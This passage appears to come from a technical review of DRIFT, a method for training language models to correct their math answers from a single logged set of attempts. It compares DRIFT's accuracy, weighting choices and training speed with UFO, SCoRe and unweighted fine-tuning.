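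With 16 conversations per problem, 5.8% of the problems had no success. With four, 11.5% had no success and another 52.9% had only successes. Mu and colleagues report that the weights then become nearly uniform and that accuracy approaches that of unweighted fine-tuning. The failed problems probably do limited harm, because training a model on its own answers with equal weights does not, on average, move it away from where it started. These examples mainly pull it back towards π₀.

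Subtracting 1 from every weight would remove this pull, because a group of attempts with equal rewards would then contribute nothing. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a weight in online training of diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked words. But the subtraction also gives failures in other groups a negative weight, which is risky when training on a fixed log. For DRIFT, it would be simpler to leave out the problems with no success.

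### The experiments

Mu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems for 200 updates each and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks and three multiple-choice benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved within five attempts. SCoRe is an online method that trains a model to correct its first answer once.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
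|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
| Same log, all weights equal to 1 | 54.9 | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| SCoRe | 57.4 | 52.9 | – |
| UFO | 60.2 | 56.1 | 67.9 |
| DRIFT | 60.5 | 55.6 | 68.3 |

DRIFT and UFO score within half a point of each other on all three models. The results table has no error margins, so it is unclear whether either method is better. But the similar scores show that, on this task, one log from the untrained model can replace new conversations at every update without an evident loss of accuracy.

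The comparison with weights of 1 is the best evidence that the weights matter, because everything else is the same. DRIFT is 5.6 points ahead on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 points ahead on Qwen2.5-7B. However, the gain may come simply from training less on wrong answers. About 26% of the logged conversations ended in failure, but under DRIFT they have only about 6% of the total weight, nearly all of it from problems with no successful conversations. Fine-tuning on the same log with all failures removed would show how much the exponential weighting adds beyond discarding them, but the comparison does not include that method.

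The averages also combine two different abilities. DRIFT scored higher than UFO on mathematics, with 49.5% to 48.5% for the smaller Qwen model and 41.2% to 39.9% for Llama. UFO scored higher on the multiple-choice tests, with 71.8% to 71.5% and 72.3% to 70.1% respectively. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so a model that guessed at random but never repeated an option would always succeed within five attempts. In one chemistry example, UFO's model repeated the same reasoning while trying different options until it reached the right one. DRIFT's model chose the right option at once, but based its choice on a false account of the reaction. Higher scores on these tests may therefore reflect less repetition rather than better reasoning.

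The repetition penalty accounts for part of DRIFT's gain. Without it, the smaller Qwen model's average fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. On MATH500, the model trained with the penalty solved 38.6% of problems on the first attempt and 58.2% within five, so it corrected about a third of its initial failures.

DRIFT's main advantage is its short training time. Mu and colleagues timed 200 updates, including conversation generation, on two sets of four GPUs. As the maximum number of turns grew, UFO became much slower, while DRIFT slowed only slightly and stayed close to the speed of ordinary fine-tuning.

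Of the values of β tested, 0.1 worked best. Larger values made the weights more equal and reduced the gain from later attempts. Smaller values concentrated the weight on a few conversations and made training less stable. Changing the wording of the feedback message had little effect, but this does not test random replies, because each version used one fixed message.

A single log also limits DRIFT to corrections that the reference model produced. Mu and colleagues tested a partial remedy on the smaller Qwen model. They trained it for 100 updates, generated a new log with the updated model, and trained for another 100. The average rose from 60.5% to 61.2%. Using UFO for the second 100 updates instead gave a larger gain, 2.3 points more than 200 updates of UFO alone. Unweighted fine-tuning followed by UFO did not improve on UFO alone.
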